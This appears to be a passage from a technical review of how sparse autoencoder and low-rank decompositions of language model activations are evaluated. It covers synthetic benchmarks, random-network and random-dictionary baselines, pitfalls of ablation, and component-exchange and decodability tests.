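*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. Most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The SAEs had 4,096 latents because real SAEs are also assumed to have fewer latents than the model has features. The best SAEs detected individual features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was present in the activations.

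In the benchmark, reconstruction can also improve while recovery gets worse. With fewer dimensions, features overlapped more, and SAEs that select latents one after another explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but weaker effect in most SAEs. These correlations come from 25 shared factors that make many features active together, so a method with a separate low-rank part L might assign some of the activations to L even though the benchmark contains only sparse features.

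The two benchmarks differ in how much their active features interfere with each other. If k features with random directions and equal strengths are active in d dimensions, the others typically change the measured strength of any one by a fraction √(k/d). This fraction is 0.45 for Korznikov and colleagues' data, 0.21 for SynthSAEBench and 0.15 for 50 active features in Gemma-2-2B. A method that fails on Korznikov and colleagues' data may therefore still work on Gemma.

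Scores also depend on how one pairs latents with true features, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Korznikov and colleagues compare each feature with its nearest latent, so one latent can count for several features. SynthSAEBench pairs each latent with only one feature and averages the cosines, which gives values between 0.56 and 0.79. Multidimensional parts need another score. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) plants 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, and finds that SAEs capture their subspaces best at intermediate sparsity.

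Planted data can also expose bad tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and a perfect oracle built from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths. One common score measures how much ablating a few latents removes a bias from a deliberately biased classifier. It ranked the oracle below 11 of the trained SAEs. Another score tests whether ablating the latents for one class damages the classifier more for that class than for the others. At its standard setting, this score had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Deng and colleagues' low-rank path improved a score of this second kind, so that improvement is weak evidence. Scores based on predicting a property from a few latents agreed much better with the truth.

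### Random networks, frozen dictionaries and clusters

A test that gives the same result for a trained network and a random one can't show what training produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent was active. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Their accuracy fell nearly to chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

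Part of the explanation may be simple algebra. If a random matrix W multiplies activations of the form L + DS, the result is

W(L + DS) = WL + (WD)S

A random linear layer leaves the sparse codes in its input unchanged and cannot raise the rank of the background, so sparse and low-rank structure in the input can survive the layer. Small simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers may even make activations look sparser.

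Context components need this control at least as much as sparse features do. With small random weights, attention scores are nearly equal, so attention averages earlier tokens almost uniformly. This average changes slowly along the text even in an untrained network. A researcher who finds a slow or low-rank part should therefore apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results.

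Heap and colleagues did find one measure that distinguished trained networks from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few. Topics that persist across different words would therefore be suitable to look for in L.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

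| SAE | Variance explained (JumpReLU, 160 active) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of random ones | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The SAE in the second row also scored 0.88 for the accuracy of its latents' descriptions, against 0.90 for the trained one. But its directions are less random than they sound, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each to turn by 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore end with a cosine of 0.6 to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully random versions do clearly worse on both measures. Their editing scores are still surprisingly high, perhaps because the test trains a mask to select which latents to change, and a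 good selection can work even when the latents are mediocre.

K-means clustering is an even simpler baseline. It replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of centres, which amounts to a code with one active entry. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, a few thousand to 16,000 centres explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. Large activations can inflate such figures. In GPT-2, first tokens account for most of the variance, so one centre for them and one for all other tokens could explain most of it.

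The natural baseline for L is PCA with the same rank. PCA already minimises the squared reconstruction error at that rank, so any argument for a different L needs evidence other than reconstruction error.

### Repeating the fit

Repeating a fit with new random seeds shows whether the result depends on the starting point, as it does for many SAE latents. Low-rank parts should be compared by the largest angle between their subspaces, not the average. Fits should also be repeated at different ranks. If the data contain a distinct 24-dimensional part, fits of rank 16 should lie almost inside it, and fits of rank 32 should contain it plus eight directions that change from run to run. If every increase in rank adds another stable direction, 24 is not a special rank. The sparsity penalty and the type of text should also be varied, since a component that appears only in legal documents may reflect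 those documents rather than the network.

A stable result can still be wrong, as PCA shows. But instability limits how much one can conclude from any comparison, and evaluation adds its own noise. Chanin ran the same tests on the same Gemma SAE five times with different seeds. For predicting a property from five latents, a difference of only 0.008 between two single runs was enough to be reliable on the better test. For the class-specific ablation score with 50 latents, the difference had to be 0.083, and the average score was 0.094.

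### Why removing a large component proves little

Removing a large component can damage a model whatever that component represents, so ablation may not fully answer the objection to activation-only methods, even though it measures an effect on the network's output. Suppose one layer adds 100 to a channel on every token, and the next layer subtracts 100. The constant carries no information about the text, but zeroing the channel between the two layers gives later computations a value of −100 that they never received in training.

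Removing a component also distorts the rest of the activation when normalisation rescales what is left. If the component makes up 80% of the activation's squared length, restoring the original length multiplies the remainder by 1/√0.2, so every remaining feature appears about 2.2 times as strong as usual. Effects like these could partly explain why loss rose sharply after Deng and colleagues removed their rank-24 component.

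A control should match the recovered part in both dimension and size. A random 24-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304 channels contains on average only 1% of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes the activation far less than removing the recovered part does. One can instead take the vector removed from each token, apply the same random rotation to all of them, and subtract the rotated vectors. This preserves the dimension, the size on every token and the pattern over the text.

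This control is also flawed, because it changes the activation's length differently than true removal does. In the 80% example, true removal shrinks the activation to 45% of its length, while subtracting a rotated vector typically lengthens it to 134%. A further control should therefore rescale the altered activations to the length they have after true removal. Deng and colleagues compared their component with 24 principal directions, which match it in dimension but not necessarily in the length removed from each token.

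One can also replace the component with the one from the same position in an unrelated text, which keeps its size but destroys its information about the original text. If replacement does little harm but deletion does severe harm, the network depends on something in that subspace but makes little use of what it represents about the text.

Small parts have the opposite problem, because ablation can miss them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. Every feature had a latent whose direction matched it with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9. In a well-trained SAE, two of these latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded SAE. Ablating such a latent changes nothing on inputs where the feature is present. Some of these cases involve two features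 that point in opposite directions, since a latent that can't be negative is active for only one of them. Steering along the latent's direction, with the right sign, could still produce the other feature. Ablation and steering therefore test different things, and neither can replace the other.

### Exchanging one part and keeping the other

A stronger test replaces one part and holds the other fixed. Given an activation from each of two texts, with context components L₁ and L₂ and sparse parts D s₁ and D s₂, one can construct L₂ + D s₁. If the split is right, the model should behave as if the event from the first text had occurred in the context of the second. This predicts which behavior should stay the same as well as which should change, so general damage can't easily be mistaken for success.

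This test can even detect the ambiguity in the legal text. "Okafor" has the activation (1, 1, 1) there, with the topic in the first channel. Suppose a football report has the topic (−1, 0, 0), so that the same name has the activation (−1, 1, 1). Two splits reconstruct both activations perfectly:

| Split | Legal context | Legal event | Football context | Football context + legal event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
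| Intended | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Half the topic in the event | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (−0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

With the intended split, the exchange produces exactly the network's activation for "Okafor" in the football report, whereas with the other split the topic cancels out and the result matches the activation from neither text. One can make the same comparison in a real model whenever the same event occurs in two contexts, by checking whether the model goes on to write about football and still treats "Okafor" as the same name. One can then repeat the test with the events exchanged instead.

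Some of the evidence for context parts comes from experiments that replaced them. Dong and colleagues extended a model's usable context by stretching its positional vectors, and Yan and colleagues shifted predictions as expected by using mixtures of task vectors. Neither experiment replaced the sparse part as well.

A failed exchange is harder to interpret. Where context and token interact strongly, as in Yan and colleagues' second experiment, the sum L₂ + D s₁ may be an activation that the network never produces. The choice of direction also matters, because the best direction for measuring a part may not be the best for editing it. Suppose a topic has the direction (1, 0) and a feature for judges has the direction (1, 1). Projecting onto (1, −1) measures the topic without interference from the judge feature. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the topic's strength by 2 and lowers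 the judge feature's by 1, while adding (1, 0) changes only the topic.

### Equal error, different information

Two decompositions with the same error and sparsity need not preserve the same information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with a two-dimensional construction. For example, suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first token as (1.5, 0) and the other reconstructs the second as (0, 1.5), with no other errors. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per token, but each distorts a coordinate that the other preserves.

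To measure this, Deshpande uses ridge regression, a linear prediction method that penalises large weights. For activations X, now with one row per token, and a list y of values to predict, the fitted predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here n is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty weight. The distortion is the squared size of K_X − K_X̂, which compares predictions made from the activations with those made from their reconstruction X̂. Losing a direction with singular value σ adds σ² to the squared error, but only (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² to the distortion. This contribution to the distortion never exceeds 1, so one very large direction cannot outweigh all the others.

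Deshpande added this distortion to the training loss of GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 32 of them active per token. Over three pairs of runs, the distortion was 10.6% to 11.4% lower than in ordinary SAEs, while reconstruction error changed by less than a third of a percent. About two thirds of randomly chosen prediction targets clearly benefited, but roughly 9% became worse.

Better decodability did not make the SAEs better in every other respect. With their reconstructions inserted, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text stayed slightly closer to the original model's than with the ordinary SAEs, but its accuracy at choosing the right name in a sentence was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. In a single comparison on Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents did not improve either. The distortion is also zero for any rotated copy of the activations, because a new regression can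 adapt to the rotation, even though the network cannot. Decodability therefore does not show whether the network can use the information or whether a few latents represent it.

### Claims that rest on reconstruction and examples

Many claims about activations rest on a low reconstruction error and a set of readable examples. These are evidence that a decomposition summarises the activations compactly and that people can describe some of its parts. They do little to show that the parts are the network's own, because nearly random dictionaries and random networks can produce similar results.

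Some applications may need only a compact, readable summary. Someone searching for documents about a legal topic, for example, can check the results directly without knowing whether the model uses the topic direction. A claim about how the model works needs more evidence. For a low-rank context component, that evidence should at least include comparisons with PCA of the same rank and with a random network, and an exchange that changes the context but not the events. Without these tests, it is safer to conclude that the activations contain a low-rank part than that the model represents context in it.
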